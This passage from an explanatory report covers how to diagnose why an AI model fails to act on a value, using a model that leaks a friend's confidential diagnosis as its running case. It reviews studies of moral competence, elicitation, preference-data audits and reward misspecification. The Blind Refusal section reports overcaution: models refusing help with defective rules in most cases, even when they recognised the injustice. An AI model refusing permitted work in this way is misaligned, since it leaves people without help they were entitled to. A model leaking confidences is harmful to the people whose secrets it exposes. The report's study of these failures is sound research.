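High scores are subject to what a 2026 roadmap in *Nature* by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities calls the facsimile problem. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, a trade-press report on the roadmap, explains that a model's ethical answers may mirror patterns in its training data without any ethical reasoning behind them. For example, a model that lists "confidentiality" among the considerations in Alex's case may be repeating a pattern from thousands of ethics exercises that pair a secret with a diagnosis.

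The roadmap separates moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of the considerations that matter. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of co-author Joshua May's university, describes how the researchers would test for competence. They want new questions unlikely to resemble anything in the training data, including one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. They also want many versions of each question, some changing a morally relevant fact and others an irrelevant one. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie protects a surprise party, and the day it is told makes no difference. The same scenarios should also run in several formats, because models have given opposite answers to identical questions in multiple-choice and short open-ended form.

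For Alex's secret, the investigator might change the listener from a colleague to Alex's doctor, or change lunch to dinner. A model that responds to the first change and ignores the second is at least picking out the relevant detail. But it could have learned from its training data to associate doctors with disclosure, which is why the roadmap recommends unfamiliar cases. May doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, but he mainly objects to people crediting models with moral expertise when no adequate test exists. That objection seems right, and it applies equally to confident claims that models lack moral competence.

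The facsimile problem is a little less troubling for diagnosis than for philosophy. An investigator who wants to know whether a model can distinguish a betrayal from a permitted disclosure may not care whether it does so by understanding the difference or by matching patterns. The investigator does need to know whether the model can still make the distinction in the situations where it leaks information.

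### Recognising a reason and acting on it

Once the failure has persisted across changes of wording, the next step is to compare what the model recognises, the values it states and how it acts. These can differ, as in Lazar's distinction between analytical and practical competence.

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tests for this kind of split with 1,290 cases in which someone asks for help getting round a rule. The rule is fair and legitimate in the control cases and defective in the others, for one of four reasons: the authority has no standing, the content is unjust or absurd, the application is unfair, or the person has a compelling reason to make an exception. For example, one user might want to evade a housing policy that discriminates against families, and another might be a journalist under authoritarian censorship. The rules come from 19 kinds of authority, including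 national governments, landlords and sports clubs.

A language model wrote the cases, and automated filters rejected any in which a reasonable person might defend the rule. Two human reviewers passed 98% of a sample of 200 finished cases. The researchers then sent the requests, with no system prompt, to 18 model configurations from seven families. GPT-5.4 classified the responses without information about which model wrote them. It recorded whether each response gave practical help and whether it engaged with the reason against the rule. Sympathy alone did not count as engagement, and offering a complaints procedure did not count as help because the user had asked for something else.

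The models declined to help in 75.4% of 19,430 responses about defective rules. They helped with 24.6% of these requests and 4.2% of the controls, so they had some sensitivity to whether a rule deserved obedience, but not much. They engaged with the reason against the rule in 57.5% of the responses about defective rules. It is tempting to conclude that in 57.5% of cases a model saw the problem and refused anyway, and the paper's abstract invites that reading. The correct figure is lower. Among the refusals, 56.5% engaged with the reason, and 56.5% of 75.4% is about 43% of all responses. The other cells follow by subtraction:

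| Responses about defective rules | Helped | Did not help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged with the reason against the rule | 14.9% | 42.6% | 57.5% |
| Did not engage | 9.7% | 32.8% | 42.5% |
| Total | 24.6% | 75.4% | 100% |

Models helped someone get round an unjust rule 26% of the time when they engaged with the reason it was unjust, and 23% of the time when they did not. Noticing the injustice made almost no difference to whether they helped.

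That link could be stronger than it looks in the data. Human reviewers found that the judge credited models with engagement too often, which would reduce the difference between the rows. The figures also pool all 18 configurations, and recognition and help might be more closely linked in an individual model than they are on average.

Pattison and colleagues conclude that models' refusals are disconnected from their ability to reason about rules, which fits Lazar's view that later training is to blame. Two results support this. GPT-5.4 helped with 9.7% of the defective-rule requests when it reasoned before answering and 9.9% when it did not, so reasoning first made almost no difference. Help rates also ranged from 7.7% for a small GPT-5.4 model to 58.0% for Grok-4, and differences in ability are unlikely to explain that range. However, the experiment did not compare any model before and after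 its safety training, which would test Lazar's view directly.

A model may also have had a better reason to refuse than respect for the rule. An automated filter flagged 57.4% of the defective-rule cases as requiring knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, for instance about cybersecurity. That figure seems to conflict with Lazar's claim that the cases carried no prospect of harm if a model helped. The models still declined 59.6% of the time in the remaining cases, so given the overall refusal rate, they must have declined about 87% of the time in the flagged ones. Danger therefore explains part of the refusal rate but leaves much of it unexplained. The judge also found that about 70% of the unhelpful responses mentioned a harm separate from breaking the rule, such as legal trouble for the user. Pattison and colleagues think this count is too high, but if even half of those mentions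 were sincere, many of the refusals reflected caution about harm rather than blind obedience to the rule.

The controls make the study a useful template. They show that Grok-4, which seemed the most willing to resist injustice, also helped with 33.5% of requests to evade good rules. An investigator studying Alex's case likewise needs matched conversations in which sharing is fine, to catch indiscriminate refusals.

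### What models say they value

Asking a model directly about its values is a poor way to learn what they are. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared what models say with what they choose, using a dataset called VALACT-15K. The dataset contains 15,000 questions with four options each, based on 3,000 Reddit requests for advice about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. Two language models wrote possible actions expressing each of ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, benevolence and power. Ten models answered the questions and filled in a standard 40-item questionnaire about their values. Fifty-five people completed the questionnaire and a sample of the scenarios, and the researchers kept the responses of the 47 who passed the attention checks.

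For each model, this gives ten scores from the questionnaire and ten from the scenarios. The correlation between the two sets averaged 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, compared with 0.41 for people. Shen and colleagues found similar correlations, mostly 0.1 to 0.3, between their smaller models' survey answers and the same models' ratings of actions in related situations.

Huang and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action, but their results support a more modest claim. A correlation over ten values is very imprecise. If we treat the values as a random sample, the 95% interval around 0.32 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. Having ten models helps little, because their choices in the scenarios were almost identical, with correlations between models of 0.99 or more. The comparison with people also gives reason to doubt that the gap is a defect peculiar to AI. "Action"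 here means picking one of four written options, so even the second set of scores does not closely measure what a model would do with access to someone's email.

In the study, rewording the prompts changed the questionnaire scores by 9.3% on average, relative to their size, but the scenario choices by only 2.5%. The questionnaire is therefore the less trustworthy measurement, and an investigator who has to choose should put the model in the situation rather than ask it to describe itself.

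Another part of the experiment better separates recognition from use. When Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four models to choose the option that best expressed it, the models were right 88.7% of the time, compared with 91.3% for two human experts on a small sample. Accuracy fell when the models were told to answer as a person who strongly held the value. The largest drop was 6.6 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement. The options had not changed, so failure to identify the relevant action cannot explain the whole drop. But the drop is small, and a person who values achievement might reasonably put something else first on a given day, so a model playing that person might too.

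### Bringing the value out

If a model leaks information in conversation, the investigator should next try to elicit the missing behaviour by prompting or a little further training. A study of cultural knowledge shows that elicitation can have a large effect and can take very little prompting.

When someone asks GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answers orange. When someone asks about pumpkins in Japan, it answers green, which is correct. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, measured this difference for seven models, using questions about names, cities and customs. They compared a question in English that stated the user's country with the same question in the local language and no country:

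$$\text{gap} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{country stated, in English}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no country, in local language})$$

The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 for one small multilingual model, Aya-8B, in Bengali. It was smaller in larger models, falling from 35 points to 22 between the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and from 37 to 20 between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. These models date from 2024, and the figures for current ones may well be lower.

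The formula changes both the language and the mention of a country, so a model that is bad at Bengali would also show a gap. Veselovsky and colleagues at least partly addressed this by keeping the question in the local language and putting one cultural word in front of it, such as a local dish or currency. The gap shrank greatly for every model and language. A word for a dish cannot teach a model which names are common in Turkey, so the model must already have had that knowledge.

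However, elicited behaviour can be a caricature of the value. When the prompts stated the country, the models' short stories became more alike and more stereotyped. Steering, which adds a direction to a model's internal activity, produced local answers with less of this effect. In the privacy case, a prompt that stresses confidentiality may make a model refuse to tell Alex's doctor about the illness. That would show that the model responds somewhat to the idea of secrecy, but not that it understands which people should have which information.

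Cues therefore work best when the investigator adds them gradually. The first might be a neutral question, such as whether there is anything to consider before replying. A later one might mention privacy, and the last might state that Alex told the friend in confidence. If the neutral question is enough to prevent the leak, the model could already draw the relevant distinction from the original conversation, so a missing feature probably doesn't explain the leak. Success with the last cue is much weaker evidence against a missing feature, because the prompt supplied the fact that the model may have failed to work out. The investigator should also add the same cues to the matched conversations where sharing is fine.

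### From dignity in 2024 to moral sensitivity in 2026

Researchers have drawn strong conclusions from the difference between how AI systems answer questions that name a value and questions that only imply one. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot three questions that mentioned dignity, including whether a policeman in nineteenth-century South Africa violated an Indian man's dignity by ordering him off the pavement. The chatbots answered all of these acceptably. They were also given four scenarios in which a human value was at stake but the question did not name it. Of the twelve responses, nine were failures, two were mixed and one was a success. Khamassi and colleagues took this as evidence that the systems did not understand the values they could define.

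Some of the answers came from GPT-3.5, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, and seven prompts are very few. The results also fit another explanation. A chatbot that discusses dignity well when someone mentions it but otherwise overlooks it may have the concept and lack the habit of applying it. Khamassi and colleagues could not distinguish between the two explanations because they did not try intermediate cues.

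More recent models do far better at finding what matters morally in a written case. Lazar's group generated more than 4,000 cases, kept 1,000, and asked models to list the morally relevant features of each one. When the group added distractions, including irrelevant detail and a surrounding chat transcript, the models largely picked out the same features as before. A model with half a billion parameters could not do this, so the test was not trivial.

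This is a large improvement, but it does not quite answer the 2024 study. Khamassi and colleagues wanted to know whether chatbots would notice a value without a cue, and Lazar's group gave the models a cue by telling them to look for morally relevant features. Lazar concedes that someone who has condensed a real situation to under 500 words has already picked out most of what matters. In *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of how researchers evaluate moral competence, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also doubt that success on carefully chosen scenarios carries over to real deployments.

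A model that identifies the relevant features may still judge them inconsistently. Zhu and Lazar cite an experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. A model might list the fact that Alex spoke in confidence as relevant in both a calm conversation and a tearful one, but keep the secret only in the calm one. The investigator should therefore record the listed considerations and the final choice separately.

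### Why failed elicitation does not prove inability

Successful elicitation shows that a model can do something under some conditions, but a failure shows only that the conditions tried were not enough. This is easy to forget after hundreds of failed attempts.

*Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026), a small study, gives a stark example, though not about values. Shigemura collected 300 stories and pieces of practical advice from three leading models and looked for problems solved by supernatural intervention or unexplained coincidence. There were none, even in the stories, which puts the rate below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. When Shigemura asked the models directly for such solutions, they supplied them in 80 to 87% of attempts. The exact percentages are unreliable because Shigemura alone judged the outputs, added the direct requests after the fact, and named examples of what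 to produce in one of the prompts. But the models can clearly write about divine intervention. Although the 300 outputs gave a precise estimate of what the models did with one kind of prompt, they gave almost no information about what the models could do with another.

A refusal can also hide ability. In the cultural study, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names when the prompt gave no cultural context. Veselovsky and colleagues attribute this to safeguards against bias. Scoring those refusals as ignorance would have understated what the model knew. Similarly, a model may decline to discuss Alex's illness, so the investigator can't learn whether it can distinguish a doctor from a colleague. The investigator can get around this by asking about fictional people, or by asking the model to judge someone else's reply instead of writing its own.

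Reward models have to be tested differently because they output a number, not an explanation. The investigator can add a sentence to the prompt saying that Alex spoke in confidence, and see whether the leaking reply's score falls relative to the discreet one's. If it does, the model can use the information when it is plainly stated. If it doesn't, the investigator can ask the question in words, using the base model from which the reward model was made. A good answer suggests that the idea was available before reward training, but doesn't show that the reward model still has it or that its form of objective could use it.

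When prompts fail to bring out a value, further training on a few examples is a stronger attempt, but the result is harder to interpret because training can also teach the value. It is easier to tell which happened if the test includes kinds of situations that the examples don't. For example, if training on a few dozen conversations about medical secrets also leads the model to protect secrets about salaries, pregnancies and job applications, the training probably drew on something the model had already learned. If the model protects only medical secrets afterwards, it may have learned a narrow new rule. If nothing improves, the investigator has to consider whether the examples were too few or too alike before concluding that the model cannot represent the value.

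## Checking whether the value was in the human data

If a model leaks Alex's diagnosis no matter how the investigator words the test, the cause may be its training data. To check, the investigator defines the value, finds the comparisons that involve it, and counts the pairs in which the two replies differ on it. The count matters most because anything the two replies share cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula.

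### A small count

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, and in 200 of them the user asks about something another person said in confidence. Both replies keep the secret in 120 and both reveal it in 50. In the other 30, one reply keeps the secret and the other reveals it. The discreet reply is more helpful in 24 of those (agreement pairs) and less helpful in 6 (conflict pairs). Reporting only that 2% of the data concern privacy would not show that just 0.3% can teach a model how much weight to give it.

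Whether 30 pairs are enough depends on how people choose. Take the earlier example, where the true weights are 1 on helpfulness and 2 on privacy, and assume that the other comparisons have already fixed the weight on helpfulness. If people choose one reply with probability $p$, a pair that differs in privacy adds $p(1-p)$ to the statistical information about the privacy weight. That is 0.197 for a conflict pair and 0.045 for an agreement pair, so

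$$6 \times 0.197 + 24 \times 0.045 = 2.26, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2.26}} = 0.66.$$

Estimates of the privacy weight would mostly fall between 0.7 and 3.3. At the low end, the model would still score the leak above the discreet reply in a conflict pair. A conflict pair gives about four times as much information about the weight as an agreement pair here, because nearly everyone makes the same choice in an agreement pair.

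Classification errors also matter more when a value is rare. If an automatic classifier wrongly marked 1% of the other pairs as differing in privacy, it would add about 100 false cases to the 30 real ones, so someone has to read the flagged pairs.

### What a count of topics can miss

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), an early audit, shows how much the results depend on how values are defined. Obi and colleagues searched journals in philosophy and the social study of technology for work on human values, and sorted what they found into seven groups. Five researchers labelled 6,501 examples from Anthropic's public preference dataset by hand. On 200 examples that all five labelled, their agreement score was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Obi and colleagues then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to assign the labels and ran it on three datasets. When people checked 500 of its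 labels, 84% were right.

Two groups, seeking information and gaining knowledge, made up about 66% of Anthropic's chosen replies and 93% of the Alpaca GPT-4 data. Justice and human or animal rights came last everywhere:

| Dataset | Examples | Share about justice and rights | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons | 19,578 | 0.04% | 8 |
| Alpaca GPT-4 | 52,002 | 0.17% | 88 |
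| Anthropic, chosen replies | 169,352 | 1.76% | 2,980 |

These figures are rough. In the hand-labelled sample of Anthropic's data, the justice share was 3.12%, nearly twice the classifier's figure for the full set. The taxonomy also splits the value at issue in Alex's case, with privacy under "justice and rights" and confidentiality under "duty and accountability". Since each example gets only one label, a tactful answer to a medical question might fall under neither category.

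In Anthropic's data, justice has the same 1.76% share among rejected replies as among chosen ones, but individual pairs may still differ on it. The labels mostly follow a conversation's topic, and the two versions in a pair are identical up to the last reply. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, so in longer conversations it may never have reached the part that differed. For WebGPT, Obi and colleagues classified only one of the two answers to each question. Their audit shows which topics are rare, but it can't show how many pairs differ on justice.

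Rarity alone does not prove that the data caused a failure, and Obi and colleagues concede that an imbalance need not make a model perform badly. If a tenth of the 2,980 Anthropic examples belonged to pairs that differed on the value, in the same mix as the small count above, the standard error would fall to about 0.21, precise enough for most purposes. The model may also have learned about the value in pretraining, or may infer it from other values. Eight examples are more worrying, but even a count that low makes the data only a possible cause of the failure.

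### Audits of the differences within pairs

More recent audits compare the chosen and rejected replies directly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify replies on topics such as immigration as supportive, opposed or neutral. They found that in two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's, the chosen and rejected replies took nearly the same positions and differed mainly in wording, tone and length. They call the effect of training on such data minimal. That seems a little strong, since in one of their runs the probability of a supportive stance on climate change rose by 27 percentage points.

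Developers often create this problem when they collect the replies, because annotators cannot choose a reply they are not shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) sampled sets of four replies from 21 language models to everyday requests. They looked for replies that expressed traditional values, such as religious ones, or "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security. On average, only 15% of the sets contained any reply expressing traditional values, and 30% contained any expressing survival values.

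*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for investigators who do not know in advance what varies between replies. It separates measurable preferences, the features on which paired replies differ, from expressed preferences, the features that predict people's choices. Each reply is converted into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and one reply's embedding is subtracted from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites its input as a few recurring features, then describes each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model names the features from examples, and another checks the names on new pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of being chosen when length is equal.

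Across seven datasets, these features captured 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. In Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset, 60% of annotators' written explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair being judged, versus 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

Some of the expressed preferences would surprise a developer. On LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often when the other reply was unsafe. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered that chance by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that people were rejecting ecological advice that was irrelevant to the request. A reward model could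 still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant. Similarly, if most of the discreet replies in a dataset are curt refusals and annotators dislike refusals, the model will learn to penalise discretion. An audit should therefore record whether the value varied, which reply people chose, and what else differed between the replies.

With only 32 features per dataset, though, the method is likely to miss rare values. The rarest feature Movva and colleagues highlight occurs in 4% of pairs, far more than the 0.3% in the small count. They also embedded the replies without the prompts. This did not hurt their predictions, but when the value being checked is privacy, it could hide whether Alex's doctor or a colleague was asking. A targeted search is better for a value the investigator can already name.

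Asking annotators what they care about cannot replace looking at their choices. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of AI replies mattered to them and then rated 29,347 replies. People who prioritised a quality tended to favour models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but they did not favour replies that scored higher on text measures designed to match it. Perhaps people misjudge what they reward, or perhaps the text measures miss what people perceive. An auditor should take the second possibility seriously because a privacy classifier is also a text measure.

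### Whether the annotators had a settled preference

A dataset can have plenty of pairs that differ in privacy and still teach nothing about it, if annotators had no preference to express. Survey researchers have known of this problem since 1964, when Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF has the same problem, and that developers should check whether answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They propose four grades of response, illustrated here with repeated ratings that the same person gave to the same PRISM reply:

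| Grade | Information about values | Example, on a scale to 100 | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference behind the answer | None | A routine reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: put together on the spot | Partial | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Improve the question |
| Measurement artefact: the task went wrong | None | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
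| Genuine preference, possibly not yet firm | Strongest | Agreement with a harsh view of insurrection leaders got 63 and 85 | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 such cases, calling 57% non-attitudes and 32% constructed preferences. These figures do not show that most annotations are non-attitudes, because the cases were selected for having ratings that differed by at least 15 points. In a wider set of near-identical PRISM items, about 20% of the repeated ratings differed that much. The finding that non-attitudes cluster on trivial content is close to circular, because the researchers used triviality to help distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences. PRISM participants also rated up to four replies to each prompt, so a greeting might deserve a lower score beside a better reply.

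The rewording test is more convincing. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues compared requests that had the same meaning but different wording. For 16.7% of these ratings, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a more technical version of the same request.

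To test annotators on privacy, the investigator could show them some of the conflict pairs again a week later, with the two replies swapped and the names and wording changed. Changing one thing at a time would show whether answers follow position or wording. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, a 2024 study, used a stricter version, asking the same people the same questions about kidney allocation ten times over two weeks and varying only the order. Including a few pairs with an obviously bad reply would help catch inattentive annotators.

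A long gap between surveys makes it harder for people to remember their answers, but it also gives them time to change their minds for good reasons. In 2023, PRISM participants described how an AI should behave. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 of them their own descriptions and asked whether these still held. This is a less demanding test than asking for a new description, because endorsing an old answer is easier than producing it again unprompted.

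When annotators consistently disagree with each other, the difficulty is in pooling their preferences. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that such disagreement can reflect error when annotators are hired to extend the designers' judgement, but may be legitimate when they represent the public.

### When the model of human choice is wrong

Even when annotators have firm preferences, a reward model can learn the wrong weight for privacy if they overlook leaks. For example, annotators might give privacy a weight of 2 and helpfulness a weight of 1, but notice a leak only half the time. When the discreet reply is less helpful, they pick it 73% of the time if they notice the leak and 27% if they don't, which averages to 50%. A Bradley-Terry model with the helpfulness weight fixed at 1 fits that average with a privacy weight of 1. When the discreet reply is also more helpful,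 they pick it 95% or 73% of the time, which averages to 84% and gives a privacy weight of 0.67. More comparisons of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be at most half the true weight.

If the Bradley-Terry assumption were right, both kinds of pair would imply the same weight. The mismatch between 1 and 0.67 therefore suggests that the assumption is wrong. An investigator who finds such a mismatch can point out the leaks to some annotators and see whether their choices change.

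Inverse reinforcement learning needs an assumed model of how people act. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much damage errors in that model can do. They measured the error by the model's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the two assign every action the same probability.

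Their first result concerns actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to push a lever. For any dataset, any assumed model and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that limit in every situation but whose reward the system gets badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The error does not come from an unlucky sample, because every recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take.

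The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. These changes can be so narrow that they barely affect the divergence, yet they affect all the data the system receives. Real people are unlikely to behave like this, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem also does not apply directly to a choice between two replies, because that is not a continuous action.

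Their second theorem rules out such cases with a smoothness condition. As the reward parameters $\theta$ change, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards by at least a fixed amount $c$, for both the person and the assumed model. Then

$$\text{expected squared error in } \theta \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average divergence},$$

so halving the error in the model of the person halves the ceiling on the error in the reward. This guarantee fails where there is a data gap. If no two replies differ in privacy, changing the privacy weight changes no choice probability, so $c$ is zero and the ceiling is infinite.

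The experiments support the more hopeful theorem. Hong and colleagues simulated people who overestimated their control over events or cared too much about immediate rewards, and found that small errors in the model of behaviour led to small errors in the reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which players often misjudged gravity and crashed. The inferred reward steadily became more accurate as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the way these people played. But each task had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, and the theory assumed that the data could identify the reward. The results provide little evidence about errors that shift weight from one value to another, which are the kind that matter for privacy and helpfulness.

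### Adding the missing data

To test whether a data gap caused the failure, the investigator adds pairs that vary in the value, retrains, and sees whether the failure goes away.

Zhang and colleagues ran a nearly ideal version of this check, in which only the candidate replies changed between conditions. They tried to teach two Llama models to favour particular values, including traditional and survival ones. Every condition used the prompts from PRISM and the same GPT-4o judge, which picked the reply that better fitted the target value. When the replies were sampled independently, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time, and drawing replies from 21 models instead of one did not solve the problem. When a single model was told to represent diverse values and wrote four replies together, win rates rose to about 70 to 90%.

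The models and training methods were the same, so neither can explain the earlier failures. Some of the gain may come from learning the quirks of the judge, which also scored the results, but it scored them in every condition. This is strong evidence that the values were missing from the data, and against the idea that the models could not represent them.

Sometimes the paired replies in the data already differ in the value, but the labels favor the wrong one. The investigator can then change labels instead of adding pairs. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 LMArena votes against refusing harmful requests and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%) without harming its other scores. A model that could not tell safe replies from unsafe ones would not have improved that much.

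A retraining that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues generated opposing replies to 9,453 prompts and trained models to prefer one side. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, strongly increased a small Llama model's support for immigration. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method for the last step of RLHF, barely changed that support when trained on the same data. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model, and weakening the penalty did allow more change.

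A preference that the model already holds can also persist through training on new data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to lean towards Democrats' or Republicans' answers to survey questions, then tried to remove the lean. Further supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, removed it when the mix was roughly balanced, but DPO on a balanced mix left it nearly intact. Some copies trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) kept their lean under all eleven mixtures tried. GRPO trains a model by comparing several of its own answers, so it provides little training signal when those answers are all the same. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models also kept biases from their base model despite changes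 in the source and amount of preference data.

The investigator therefore needs controls. In the idealised example, 200 new pairs, half conflict and half agreement, would reduce the standard error of the privacy weight to 0.2. A real network will probably need more, since it must also learn to recognise a leak. One comparison model should get the same number of new pairs with no difference in privacy, in case extra training alone improves the score. Another should get pairs that teach something it can certainly learn, such as a less formal tone. As with elicitation, the tests should include kinds of secret that the new pairs leave out, and conversations where sharing is fine. Those conversations matter because Liu and colleagues found that models often favour the majority answer more strongly than their data do, so a model trained mostly on discreet replies may start hiding Alex's illness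 from Alex's doctor.

If the tone changes but the leaks continue, the training method works and the new data were not enough. Before paying for more comparisons, it is worth checking whether the model can tell a leak from a permitted disclosure.

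## Checking whether the system had the features the value depends on

Robots are the easiest systems to check for a missing feature, because engineers often write a robot's features by hand and anyone can read the list. A language model has no such list, so tests for missing features are less direct.

### When no weights make the person look rational

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table. Its reward is a weighted sum of features: how smoothly it moves, how low it keeps the cup, and how far it stays from a laptop. A person takes hold of the arm and steers the cup around their body to protect their clothes. No feature measures distance from the person. An ordinary learning algorithm will adjust the weights anyway, because it is designed on the assumption that some setting of them explains what the person did.

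Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, proposed a way to detect this. The hypothesis space is the set of objectives the robot can consider, which here means every setting of the weights. It is misspecified when what the person wants lies far outside it. Their method starts from a standard model in which a person chooses path $x$ with probability

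$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x')}}.$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ lists the path's feature values, $\theta$ lists their weights, and $\theta\cdot\Phi(x)$ is the path's cost, the negative of its reward. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks low-cost paths. When $\beta$ is 0 they choose at random, and when it is very high they almost always choose the lowest-cost path. With two paths, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in reward multiplied by $\beta$. Engineers usually fix $\beta$ in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights. They hold the overall size of the weights constant, since doubling every weight and halving $\beta$ would give the same predictions.

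A missing feature lowers the estimate of $\beta$. Suppose the path around the person's body is jerkier, higher and closer to the laptop than the direct path, so its reward is lower under every setting of the weights. If its reward is 1 lower, someone with a $\beta$ of 3 would choose it over the direct path 5% of the time, and someone choosing at random would do so 50% of the time. Each demonstration of this path is therefore evidence that the person is acting at random, and someone who cares a great deal about coffee stains looks random to the robot. The same happened in the privacy example, where the weight on helpfulness fell from 1 to 0.45 in a reward model without a privacy feature.

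To test the method, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a real robot arm from a shelf to a table. When people were asked to keep the arm away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the right weights and a high $\beta$. When they were asked to keep it away from their own bodies, no weights stood out and $\beta$ fell to the lowest values available. Combining all 12 demonstrations made that result clearer.

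A person can also teach the robot by pushing it while it moves. The robot must then respond almost at once, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. They compare the person's push $u$ with $u^*$, the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2)}$$

The arm has seven joints, so $k$ is 7, and $\lambda$ describes how much people dislike effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down and wastes little effort, while someone twisting the cup upright may also lower it slightly by accident, which a light tap would have done. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the person's push has a squared size of 10, the estimate is 3.5 when the smallest push that lowers the cup by the same amount has a squared size of 9, but only 0.39 when that push has a squared size of 1.

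From this estimate, and from earlier pushes by people whose aims the researchers knew, the robot works out a probability $p$ that its features explain the push. It then scales its learning by that probability:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \alpha\,p\,(\Phi_{\text{pushed}} - \Phi_{\text{planned}})$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the normal size of a learning step. When $p$ is 1, the robot learns from the push as usual, and when $p$ is near 0, it learns almost nothing.

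Another 12 people then corrected a robot that carried the cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in only half of the tasks. The new rule made no detectable difference in those tasks, but in the others it brought the robot closer to the desired movement and made its weights fluctuate less. Participants reported fewer unwanted side effects. They did not rate the robot as better at the task or at understanding what they wanted, as one would expect, because a robot does not learn to hold the cup upright by ignoring a push about the cup's angle.

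A low $\beta$ does not prove that a feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose, and their data include a likely example. The robot's table feature added up the cup's height along the whole path, so the optimal path lowered the cup to the table immediately, but most people lowered it gradually. Their demonstrations looked noisy even though the robot had the feature, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the right weights. People with no settled preference would also produce a low $\beta$. Asking people to repeat a demonstration would help rule this out, since someone who takes the same odd path every time is not choosing at random.

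The robot can also estimate a high $\beta$ when it lacks the right feature. When the person started from a different position, some of the paths that avoided their body also avoided the laptop. The robot inferred from one of these paths, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. Its confidence fell when the researchers added the other demonstrations, some of which ignored the laptop. Bobu and colleagues warn that this problem is worse in systems that can express more objectives, because some objective will nearly always fit the data. For a large neural network, a good fit is therefore weak evidence that the right feature is present, unless the data are varied enough to rule out the alternatives.

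### When the feature exists but its weight is open

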